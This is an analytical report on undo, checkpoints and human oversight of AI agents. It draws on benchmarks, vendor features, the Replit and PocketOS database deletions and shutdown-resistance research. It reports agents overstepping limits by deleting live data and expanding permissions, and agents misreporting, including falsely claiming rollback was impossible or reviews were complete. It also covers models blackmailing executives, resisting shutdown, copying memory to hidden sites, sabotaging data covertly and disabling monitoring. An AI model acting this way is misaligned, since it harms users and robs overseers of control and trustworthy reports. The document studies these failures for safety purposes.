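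The researchers compared four strategies. In the first, the agent carried on from its current state. In the second, it restarted from the beginning with notes on its earlier failures. In the third, it carried on, but a second model reviewed every action and blocked any it considered unsafe. In the fourth, AgentRewind, the agent could choose an earlier checkpoint and write a note about what had gone wrong. The system then restored the files and context from that checkpoint and added the note to the context.

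| Strategy | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Safety review of each action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

One task shows why rewinding can work better than either carrying on or restarting. The agent had to repair an astronomy program while leaving six deliberately damaged test files unchanged, but it ran a tool with the wrong setting and overwrote them. The agent that carried on made new damaged files that did not match the originals. The one that restarted recovered the originals but lost its repairs, and failed in 26 attempts. The agent with AgentRewind went back to just before it had used the tool, kept its repairs and finished the task.

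The advantage was largest on tasks that took many steps. In a separate test on 50 runs that had already failed, rewinding rescued 30 percent, compared with 8 percent for continuing without rewinding. With the smaller model, however, AgentRewind completed more tasks than restarting did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A partial rollback could be worse than none. When the researchers restored the context but not the files, GPT-5.4 completed 43.9 percent of the tasks, compared with 62.2 percent when it continued without a rollback. Restoring the files but not the context gave 65.9 percent. Without the note about the failed attempt, the agent completed 51.2 percent, probably because it tended to repeat its mistakes.

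The poor result for safety review is weak evidence about human approval, because the reviewer was a small model and the system blocked an action whenever the reviewer's reply was unreadable. The experiment also measured completed tasks, not harm avoided, so a reviewer got no credit for stopping something dangerous.

These agents also had a program that alerted them to errors in their work, while the building firm's agent had no such help before the bookkeeper looked at the accounts. AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace, so it cannot undo a network request or a change in an outside service.

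### A faithful copy of a bad state

The newest checkpoint may already contain the error. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that saves an approved version of a document, then saves an experimental edit that fails a check. When a tool then crashes, a system that restores the latest checkpoint will bring back the rejected edit.

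Zhang and Liu compared their method, which restores the latest approved checkpoint, with three simpler ones: stopping at the failure, starting again, and restoring the latest checkpoint, approved or not. The first test used 16 scripted scenarios with documents and tables. In the four scenarios where the latest checkpoint was not approved, restoring it always gave the wrong version, while their method always chose the right one. They repeated the comparison with 20 documents written by a language model. Their method chose the right version for all 20, and restoring the latest checkpoint did so for none.

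Yet in all these 24 cases, both methods copied their chosen version exactly and ended with a document that passed the final check. The agent had repaired the rejected version after it was copied. Someone who checked only the accuracy of the copy or the finished document would have missed the bad starting point.

The bad starting point did no harm in these tests, since the final document was fine. But the final check in the document tests looked for something simple, such as a particular phrase or heading. A rejected version of a real contract could have other faults that neither the check nor the repair would catch.

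Another test measured how much work a checkpoint saves. When a task failed at its eighth step, starting again brought the total to 16 attempted actions, while restoring a checkpoint brought it to nine. Both checkpoint methods saved the same amount, because in this test the latest version was also an approved one.

In the last test, the software had to decide whether the agent should continue at all. In some cases the approval of the saved version had expired. In others the saved version was still good, but an earlier action might already have taken effect outside the system, so trying again could duplicate it. The software decided correctly in all 36 runs, continuing in 12 and stopping in 24. These perfect scores show that it followed its designers' rules, but not that it could work out for itself which saved versions to trust.

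### What happens after the restore

If the building firm restores the agent, its files and its database to 10:00, the agent will see the paid invoice as unpaid and may pay it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes research that demonstrated a double payment after a rollback, in a study of five agent frameworks. It also reports that in the UndoBench benchmark, simply retrying an action after a lost confirmation duplicated the action's effect in 53 percent of trials.

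Ordinary software prevents this with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving system ignore a second copy of the same request. In another benchmark, LIMBO, attaching a key to every change reduced the duplicate rate from 28 to 4 percent. But an AI model writes its request from scratch each time. If the software derives the key from the wording or details of the request, a slightly different version will get a new key, and the bank will treat it as a new payment. The rollback therefore must not erase the record of what the agent has already sent.

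Other people and agents may also have acted in the meantime, as the purchasing agent did when it cancelled the timber. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a database table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly how it looked before the agent acted, but destroyed that person's row. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services label every change with the task that caused it, so that they could later reverse all of that task's effects. It also proposes giving each agent a private copy to work on and merging its changes at the end to expose conflicts. Most existing services were built for people making occasional, deliberate requests, so they would need considerable redesign.

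Compensating actions can also fail, for example when a supplier refuses a refund or the deadline for cancelling a hotel has passed. Wang and colleagues describe a system called Planarian that reverses remote changes by running compensating actions it recorded earlier. This works only if those actions exist and succeed. If the building firm's software marks the payment as undone when it requests the refund, it will report a complete rollback while $16,200 is still missing. The software should mark the refund as pending until the money arrives.

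### Errors that a restore would repeat

Even a perfect restore would not have fixed most of the failures that Wang and colleagues studied. They examined 95 failed runs by six multi-agent AI systems, mainly on question answering and programming. For each run, they tried to determine which error first led to the failure, how it spread and which controls could have caught it.

Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the problem was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have made the same error again.

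The typical error also appeared early, about a fifth of the way through a run, and caused a visible failure much later. A system that keeps only recent checkpoints may therefore no longer have one from before the error. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but none of the responses fully removed the error, usually because the agent changed its next action and kept the mistaken belief.

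The researchers also judged which controls would have detected the error and been able to reach it. An independent reviewer reading the overlooked evidence would have done so in 74 percent of runs, a clear task description fixed at the start in 67 percent, and human review in 33 percent. A restore would have helped in 35 runs, but checkpoints met both criteria in only one, because a checkpoint does not detect errors and someone or something else has to do so before a restore is useful.

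An AI model did the annotation, and nobody reran the tasks with these controls in place, so the percentages are informed guesses. The study also does not address payments or emails. In 92 of the runs, the agents never changed a shared or outside system, so the share of failures that a local restore could fix may be lower in ordinary office work.

### Restoring human authority

When AgentRewind restores a workspace, the agent decides when to go back and which checkpoint to use, so no person gains any control. Recoverable oversight means human supervision that people can restore after it lapses or fails, or after an agent bypasses it. In the threshold model, rollback raises *r*, the share of a mistake that someone can undo. Recoverable oversight can raise *s*, the share of the loss from waiting that a human fallback prevents, if people regain control in time to act.

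To roll back an agent, people first need credentials that the agent cannot use, change or block. They can then revoke the agent's access before repairing anything, so that it doesn't keep working while they restore its files. A careless restore can undo this, because an old snapshot may include a permission that someone has since revoked. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system in which restoring a checkpoint cannot bring back a revoked permission. The system also keeps its records of human decisions and external effects when it rolls back the rest of its state.

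The log needs similar protection, since it may be the only list of what the firm has to compensate. An agent that can edit the log could hide a payment, through a fault or on purpose. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) proposes tamper-evident records, in which any later change would be visible. Tallam draws on the old computer security principle that a system that cannot prevent a break-in should at least record it reliably.

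The agent also must not be able to control the rules used to judge it. Zhang and Liu tested a program that secretly expanded its own permissions. When the checker took its copy of the rules from that program, it accepted the run. When the checker used a copy that a trusted program had saved beforehand, it detected the change. In both cases the unauthorised action had already happened, and the check did not reverse it.

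AgentRewind stores its backups outside the agent's workspace, which protects them from ordinary edits, but an agent with administrator rights might still be able to delete them. Coding agents have already deleted real data, so at least one backup should be kept in a separate account that no agent has credentials for. The keys to that backup should also remain available when the main system fails. During the CrowdStrike outage, some companies discovered that their keys depended on the systems that had failed.

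Someone also needs the authority and time to decide. Software cannot settle whether the building firm should overwrite a colleague's work, what it should tell the customer or how hard to press the supplier for a refund. People with control may still judge badly. In a controlled study that Wang and colleagues cite, 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. The agent's own summary is a poor substitute for checking the work. In another study they cite, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68 percent of runs. In four-fifths of those runs, they claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap.

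Finally, the organisation has to practise taking back control from an agent. The studies by Zhuang and colleagues and by Zhang and Liu tested software, not whether a company's staff could do this. A realistic drill would have staff cancel the agent's access, find everything it did after the chosen checkpoint, restore the data on a spare machine and arrange the compensating actions, timing each step. It should include cases where the agent can safely resume and cases where it should stay switched off. If the drill takes six hours, the company should not give its agents permissions that would be safe only if it could recover in ten minutes.

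## Whether undo leads people to give coding agents more freedom

Companies that sell coding agents advertise undo as a reason to hand over more work. Programmers do give these agents more freedom as they gain experience, but nobody has shown that undo is the cause. Coding is still the best place to look for an effect because programmers use agents every day, much of the work is in files that software can restore, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures on how its users supervise agents.

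### What the vendors promise

On 29 September 2025 Anthropic added checkpoints to Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code now saves the state of the code before each change it makes. A user who dislikes the result can press the Escape key twice and restore the code, the conversation or both.

Anthropic's *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously* (2025) presents checkpoints as a way to "delegate tasks to Claude Code with confidence while maintaining control", and encourages users to attempt more ambitious work because they can return to an earlier version. Anthropic promoted checkpoints alongside other features for unattended work, such as subagents, which handle parts of a job in parallel.

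Microsoft makes a similar case for forks, which let a user branch off from a session and try another direction. *Reviewing and controlling agent changes*, part of the documentation for its Visual Studio Code editor, says that users who know they can go back are "free to try riskier approaches". IBM's *Rollback*, which describes the equivalent feature in the Bob coding tool, puts more emphasis on experimenting safely and recovering from unwanted changes.

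A programmer can let an agent take a riskier approach to a program without giving it riskier permissions. For example, they might let it rewrite half an application but still approve each command before it runs. These statements are therefore evidence of what the vendors hope for, which in Anthropic's case is clearly more delegation, but not of how users respond.

Claude Code's checkpoints also provide only the simplest of the three kinds of rollback, restoring files and conversation. They cover the agent's edits but not the user's edits or the effects of "bash commands", the text commands that an agent runs in a terminal. Such a command can delete a folder or erase a remote database. Anthropic recommends using checkpoints together with version control, which can help recover the folder but not the database.

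### How programmers supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two datasets. One consists of Claude Code sessions, which the company can follow from start to finish. The other is a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) from software that customers have built on Claude. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the underlying data, so Claude classified it.

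By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. They can also interrupt the agent during a turn, which lasts from when a user sends a message until the agent next stops.

| Measure | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

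Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each step beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. We would expect this pattern if correction were replacing approval. But Anthropic never mentions checkpoints in the study, and interrupting an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. The higher interruption rate may also reflect harder tasks, as the company acknowledges.

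The study cannot show what undo contributed, because Anthropic did not limit it to only some users. The comparison by experience covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anthropic released checkpoints, its rollback feature, ten days later, so nearly everyone in the comparison had undo nearly all the time. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the beginning than those who stopped after 20.

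The longest turns, the top 0.1 percent, grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. The growth began at about the time checkpoints appeared, but it can't be clearly attributed to them, because Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.5 the default model on the same day and was also promoting subagents and background tasks. The typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions can't isolate the effect of checkpoints either, since it begins in October 2025 and has no period without them.

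Only 0.8 percent of the sampled tool calls, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. If these calls were spread randomly across tasks, a task with 100 calls would have a 55 percent chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain jobs, so many coding tasks would have none and some would have several. Waghmare and Sufi rated a much larger share of agent tools as hard to reverse, but they counted tools rather than how often agents used them, and agents read and edit far more often than they send messages.

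Claude judged each action only from the surrounding text, which may not show whether a remote service keeps a copy of what an agent deletes. The 0.8 percent figure could therefore be too high or too low.

### The experiments closest to a test

No published experiment appears to have given rollback to some users, withheld it from others and measured the permissions they granted. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) suspect that easy recovery makes developers careless, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured the effect.

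The closest experiment, reported in *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026), compared two interfaces for supervising an agent that worked across several office applications. The researchers recruited 37 people, mainly from a group of students and researchers, and each person used both interfaces. One was an ordinary chat window. The other, TaskVM, showed the current state of each application, let users mark records that the agent must not change, and offered checkpoints and rollback. The researchers replayed the same recorded agent behaviour in both.

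Participants rated their trust in the agent, including their willingness to rely on it, at 5.54 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.36 with the chat window. They rated their sense of control over recovery at 5.56 with TaskVM and 4.63 with the chat window. Eleven people used rollback a total of 17 times in TaskVM, while two people used it a total of four times in the chat window.

This is some evidence that recovery tools would make people delegate more. It is weak evidence about rollback specifically, because TaskVM bundled rollback with several other features, any of which could have raised trust. The participants also didn't choose how much authority to give the agent.

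It is also unclear whether the extra trust was justified. People felt more in control with TaskVM, but their interventions succeeded no more often. With each interface, 18 of the 35 interventions that Yang and colleagues scored had succeeded by the end of the task. TaskVM users were, however, less overconfident about what the agent had done. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 13 percentage points rather than 26, though this comparison uses only about 20 answers for each interface. In separate automated tests, TaskVM restored the protected earlier state in four of six trials.

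People seem to care whether an action is reversible. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally and An (2026) had 20 students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. The students gave it wide freedom when it offered advice or the stakes were low, but wanted to confirm irreversible actions that other people would see. The tasks also differed in privacy and stakes, so reversibility is only one possible reason for the difference.

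They also found that students regretted letting the agent act without a preview, even when they rated the result a success. The students objected that the agent had gone further than they would have authorised. Restoring a file does not address that objection, so the finding counts against the idea that undo can simply replace approval.

A vendor could find out fairly easily whether undo leads people to give coding agents more freedom, by offering checkpoints to a random half of new users and comparing how often each half turned on automatic approval. The experiment would be most useful if it included some tasks that checkpoints cover and some that they don't. Users who gave the agent more freedom only on the covered tasks would be responding sensibly to a smaller risk, while those who did so on both kinds would be overestimating what they could undo. Withholding a safety feature from customers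 might be hard to defend, but the vendor could instead vary how prominently it reminds them of the feature.

### Replit: a rollback that the agent said was impossible

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. After nine days the agent deleted the live database, although Lemkin had ordered a code freeze. The database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr.

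The agent wrongly told Lemkin that rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while a Replit spokesperson told IT Brew (2026) that checkpoints had made the recovery possible. Both accounts can be true if Lemkin started the rollback himself after the agent had ruled it out.

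The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described rollback as including database changes. A user who had relied on the agent's answer might have given up on data that was still recoverable. In the threshold model, people act on the recovery they believe is available, and here that belief came from the agent that had caused the damage.

Although the rollback succeeded, Replit also moved to limit what its agent could damage. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation of development databases from live ones and a planning mode in which users can talk to the agent without risking their code. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the separation was then in testing and due to reach all users within weeks. Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and announced improvements to rollback.

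### PocketOS: backups that only looked lost

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. Jer Crane, the founder, published his account about a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

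The agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it found that a credential did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database, using an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete data. The press widely quoted the agent's later list of the safety rules it had broken, but a model's explanation after the event is poor evidence of what caused its behaviour.

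Crane believed that the backups had gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Tom's Hardware reports that Railway had recovered the missing data by 27 April, apparently in full. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer has set up its own. The deletion had made the ordinary backups "look unavailable" to the customer. The common description of the case, that an agent destroyed a database and its backups, is therefore only partly accurate, because PocketOS could no longer reach them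 but Railway still held the data.

| | What Crane described | What Railway described |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | Deleted with the volume | Apparently unavailable, with further copies off-site |
| Token | All tokens had full control | Narrower tokens existed, but this one covered the whole account |
| Undo | None | 48 hours for deletions from the dashboard, none for the agent's route |

Railway's dashboard, the website where people manage their projects, already delayed deletions for 48 hours. The agent instead sent its command directly to the older interface that other software uses, where deletion was immediate. Railway has since extended the delay to that interface and to the backups, and Abdelwahab says the company will reconsider how it presents the choice of tokens. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, Cursor and Anthropic had announced no comparable changes.

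The same command was thus irreversible on one Friday and reversible a few days later, though its wording hadn't changed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) argues that an operation can be undone only if its designers built it to keep what is needed to reverse it. A company that decides which operations an agent may use is therefore also deciding which of the agent's mistakes can be undone, and it can't decide well without knowing what its supplier keeps.

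Even Railway's fallback has limits. In the support forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later customer who had erased data from inside a database asked for the same recovery. The customer was told these were "two very different scenarios" because the PocketOS agent had deleted a whole volume through Railway's own system.

The copies that saved PocketOS were stored where the agent could not reach them. Monitoring needs the same protection because OpenAI's agents have weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine coding work, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes.

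Neither incident supports the theory that confidence in undo led people to take more risks. Crane did not know how much his token allowed, and Replit's design gave its agent direct access to live data. In both cases the agent had broad access, and nobody had weighed that access against the ability to recover.

### Correction instead of approval

It is often sensible to give an agent more freedom when its mistakes become easier to repair. In an invented example, an agent takes 100 actions to finish a task, and a person who always notices mistakes spends ten seconds approving each action. Two of the actions are bad edits, each of which takes 30 minutes to repair by hand or two minutes with a checkpoint. There is also a 1 percent chance that the agent deletes something outside the checkpoint, which would take 40 hours of work to fix.

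| Arrangement | Approving | Repairing edits | Expected loss from a deletion | Total, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checkpoints, approve everything | 17 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| No checkpoints, approve nothing | 0 | 60 | 24 | 84 |
| Checkpoints, approve nothing | 0 | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| Checkpoints, approve only what they can't undo | Under 1 | 4 | 0 | About 4 |

Checkpoints cut the time lost without approvals from 84 minutes to 28, but requiring approval for every action is still better, at 17. A programmer who thinks only about edits would put the loss without approvals at 4 minutes and wrongly turn approvals off. The best arrangement lets the agent edit freely but requires approval for every deletion.

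Undo may also lead to better reviews, because people could be asked to approve only the actions that can't be undone. Someone who has to approve 100 harmless edits soon stops reading them, a problem known as warning fatigue, and would be more likely to read a single request about a database. But the software has to know beforehand which actions it can't undo, and in the PocketOS case, whether the command could be undone depended on which of two routes it took.

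Drivers may make a mistake similar to the programmer's. Risk compensation is when people take more risk because they are protected, which offsets some or all of the protection. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that American drivers drove more aggressively once they had seat belts, and a 2004 paper that linked compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey to rougher play. The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further, proposing that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to return to it.

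The idea is much more convincing in its weaker form, in which people cancel out only part of a protection and so are still safer with it. Road deaths per person in the United States are about half what they were around 1970, which is hard to reconcile with drivers returning to a fixed level of risk, though better roads and medical care also contributed. Bhatia and Neuman accept that researchers still dispute the effect even in road safety.

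The effect could be larger in coding than in driving. A driver with a seat belt still very much wants to avoid a crash, but a programmer with a good checkpoint loses almost nothing from a bad edit. The reward for taking the risk is also immediate, because the approval requests stop. The extra freedom would do little harm if it applied only to files, but it becomes dangerous when a setting the programmer chose with edits in mind also lets the agent run commands that no checkpoint covers.

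Bhatia and Neuman worry more about the companies that build agents than about their users. A developer who wants a smooth product may let the agent act on weaker evidence of what the user wanted, because automatic recovery will hide most of the resulting errors. Economists call this moral hazard, because the developer benefits while others suffer from the failures. The PocketOS case shows how the harm can spread even when the data is recovered, since rental firms that had never used an AI agent lost a Saturday's work.

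One proposed remedy is to record each recovery permanently against the reputation of the agent that made it necessary, as aviation safety programmes record near misses. This would keep errors visible even when they are easy to undo. But if every rollback hurts an agent's reputation, its developer has a reason to avoid rolling back, so the record would work better if the developer could not control when recoveries were recorded.

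### Stopping without losing the work

Undo could also lead people to give agents less freedom. Suppose a programmer leaves an agent to move a company's website to a new server overnight. At 2 a.m. the agent may need a password it doesn't have. If stopping would lose five hours of work, the programmer has good reason to give it an administrator's password before going to bed. With a checkpoint, the agent can stop, keep its progress and wait until morning. The programmer loses some time but doesn't have to grant a broad permission in a hurry.

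The same saved state therefore has two opposing effects. It lets people reverse an agent's mistakes, so those mistakes do less harm, which is a reason to give the agent more freedom. It also lets interrupted work resume where it stopped, and because waiting is then less disruptive, there is less reason to let the agent act without approval. Zhang and Liu's tests showed that resuming can save a lot.

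There is much less evidence for the second effect, that people withhold a permission because the agent can safely wait. Vendors advertise the first effect, and none of the studies asked about the second. The PocketOS case does show that the opportunity exists, because its agent ran into a credential problem in a test environment, where waiting for an answer would probably have caused very little trouble.

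Users are also more likely to notice the first effect. Turning off approvals saves time in every session, whereas a narrower token helps only when something goes wrong. Most people will probably turn off approvals and leave the permissions as they are, but a supplier can change this by making narrow permissions the easy choice. Railway's newer connection for AI tools issues short-lived tokens and asks users to choose which projects the agent may access. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data never used that connection, because it had found an older token on the same computer.

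## AI models that are told they will be replaced

When a developer retires or retrains an AI model, the model loses the ability to act. Some researchers argue that this gives a capable model a reason to resist, much as a threatened government has a reason to launch its missiles early. If they are right, a promise that the model will continue in some form might reduce the pressure to resist, as having a successor who would survive an attack reduces the pressure on a president to launch early.

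### Why a system with goals might resist shutdown

An AI system can have a reason to stay switched on even if it has no survival instinct. If its only goal is to keep a warehouse stocked, it has to be on to do that, and the same is true of almost any other goal. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trace this reasoning to Stephen Omohundro's 2008 paper on AI drives and to two later mathematical results.

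Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that where shutdown is a final state, avoiding it is optimal under most reward functions. Roughly, if a system could end up in any of ten states, one of which is "off", and we assigned its preferences at random, it would prefer one of the other states nine times in ten. But "most" here counts all possible goals equally, while developers do not choose goals at random and try to train models that accept being switched off.

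In the second result, the off-switch game of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), a robot that wants only what its human wants has a reason to accept oversight while it is uncertain what that is, and loses that reason as it becomes confident. Suppose an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Letting the human decide is worth 6, if the human always stops harmful actions and never stops good ones. Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, and the human wrongly stops good actions one time in ten. Deferring is then worth 9 and acting is worth 10, so the robot does better by disabling its off switch.

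The incentive is stronger if the model has only one chance to act. Suppose its attempt to prevent its replacement would succeed 5 percent of the time. If replacement would end all pursuit of its goal, a failed attempt would leave the model no worse off, so even a 5 percent chance is worth taking. But if accepting replacement leaves a 30 percent chance that a successor, or the same model after a restart, will achieve the goal, and a failed attempt would forfeit that chance, resisting makes sense only if it would succeed more than 30 percent of the time. A credible promise of continuity would therefore reduce the incentive to act first, as a second-strike capability does.

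All this assumes that a model has fairly stable goals beyond its current task, recognises that shutdown threatens them, and acts accordingly. Today's models may not work like that. A model can also resist for simpler reasons, such as a strong habit of finishing what it has started. Zhang and colleagues therefore define self-preservation as behaviour that prevents, delays or reverses a model's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, and make no claim about intent.

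### The blackmail experiments of 2025

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) summarises the design, in which each model worked as an agent with access to a fictional company's emails. The agent could learn that another AI would replace it or that the company's new strategy conflicted with its assigned goal. In the best-known scenario, the emails also revealed that the executive responsible for the replacement was having an affair.

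Faced with both a threat of replacement and a conflict of goals, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Either condition alone led some models to behave harmfully. When the researchers removed both, the models did not blackmail the executive.

An earlier version of the test is more relevant to continuity because it varied whether the replacement would share the model's values. Anthropic's Claude 4 system card, published in May 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in 84 percent of runs even when emails said that its replacement would share its values and be more capable. The rate was higher when the emails implied different values, but Anthropic does not give the figure. Since the rate cannot exceed 100 percent, the assurance of shared values reduced blackmail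 by at most 16 percentage points.

This appears to count heavily against the idea that a model will resist replacement less if its successor shares its goals. If Claude Opus 4 had cared only about its values, it should have welcomed a more capable successor that shared them. But the only assurance that the successor did so was a line in an email, which the model could not check. Anthropic had also designed the scenario so that the only options were blackmail and accepting replacement. Given other options, the model strongly preferred to argue its case ethically, such as by emailing decision-makers.

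The model may also have treated the situation as fiction. In the June experiments, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where it said the scenario was real, but in 6.5 percent of those where it said it was being tested. The difference suggests that the model was not just acting for the examiners, though what a model says about a scenario may not reflect how it processed the scenario.

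### How the models of 2026 behave

heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the original test. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers attribute the earlier results mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model used no tools. They say that in an unfamiliar situation, Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like the AI characters in the fiction it had learned from.

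Two findings support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Training can also have the opposite effect. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on short example answers in which an AI argued that shutdown would waste its accumulated context and unfinished work. The trained models then argued for their own continuation in longer conversations about shutdown and replacement.

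If models learned blackmail from stories, better training would address it more directly than a promise to them. The behaviour could still do harm, because a model imitating a desperate machine from fiction can send a real blackmail email.

A perfect score on a well-known test is also limited evidence. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models did. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 percent when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested.

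Lynch and colleagues searched for new failures in about 14 current models and mostly found models defending values rather than themselves. In one simulated laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that would remove another model's capacity to withdraw consent, then secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported success. It intervened in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly, while ten other models never intervened covertly in 200 runs. In a different scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro was instructed to comply gracefully with shutdown, but it copied its memory files to a public site and then, when the operator objected, to a hidden one. The researchers deliberately searched for such cases, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use.

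*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found lower rates in a much more ordinary test. It interrupted recorded programming tasks with an instruction to stop and presented them to seven models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply between 0.8 and 3.6 percent of the time, depending on the set of tasks. When they gave a reason, they usually mentioned unfinished work or doubts that the instruction was genuine. The rates may have been so low partly because the instructions did not threaten deletion.

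### The closest test of guaranteed continuity

Zhang and colleagues varied the threat. They gave 15 models tools, and a simulated human handed each model a decision about itself, such as whether to report a fault that would lead to its own removal, and then stayed silent. Agents showed some self-preservation in 26.4 percent of 6,944 runs, ranging from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70 percent of those cases, the step the human needed never happened. In 35 percent of the cases, the agent promised to take the step and then did not.

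The total includes some fairly innocent behaviour. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61 percent, but in 43 percent of its cases it handed the decision back to the human. The researchers count this as delay because the human had already delegated the decision, though someone worried about human authority might prefer that the model hand it back.

In 12 of the scenarios, the researchers changed one condition at a time. Three of the changes bear directly on guarantees:

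| Scenario | Agent resisted and the needed step did not happen | Agent resisted, citing its own fate | Agent resisted, citing its task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: permanent deletion, no backup, weak cover for the agent's work | 24% | 10% | 12% |
| Restricted mode, with data and configuration kept | 12% | 3% | 12% |
| Others can reliably do the work without the agent | 16% | 10% | 6% |
| The step happens unless the agent blocks it | 16% | 19% | 9% |

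Replacing deletion with restriction had the largest average effect of any change, and it was the only one that reduced resistance in which agents cited their own fate. This is the best evidence so far that continuity matters. It is weaker evidence for storing a retired model, because a restricted agent is still running and has some influence. The effect also differed greatly between models, with blocking falling by 39 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and barely changing for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

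Other experiments on permanence have produced conflicting results. Palisade Research asked models to solve maths problems and warned them that continuing would trigger a script that shut them down. Some models sabotaged the script, and *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that resistance rose when Palisade told the models they would never run again. Zhang and colleagues describe that increase as modest and limited to models that already resisted. They also cite a study in which telling agents they would be permanently terminated had no clear effect on whether they broke rules.

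The third row of the table shows the effect of a reliable human fallback. In the original scenarios, the arrangements for doing without the agent had about a 30 percent chance of covering its work. When the researchers substituted a reliable arrangement, such as a rehearsed manual routine in a hospital pharmacy, resistance that cited the task fell by half. A fallback that covers the task can make shutdown easier when a model resists to protect the task, but not when it resists to protect itself.

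Agents asked to uninstall themselves and delete their memory resisted in 10 percent of runs. When that memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, they resisted in 54 percent. Keeping a second copy would remove this reason for resisting without promising the agent anything.

### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights (the stored parameters) of every model it has released publicly and of future models that it uses significantly inside the company. The promise lasts for at least as long as Anthropic exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic will interview it about its development and use and record any preferences about later models, but the company does not commit to acting on them.

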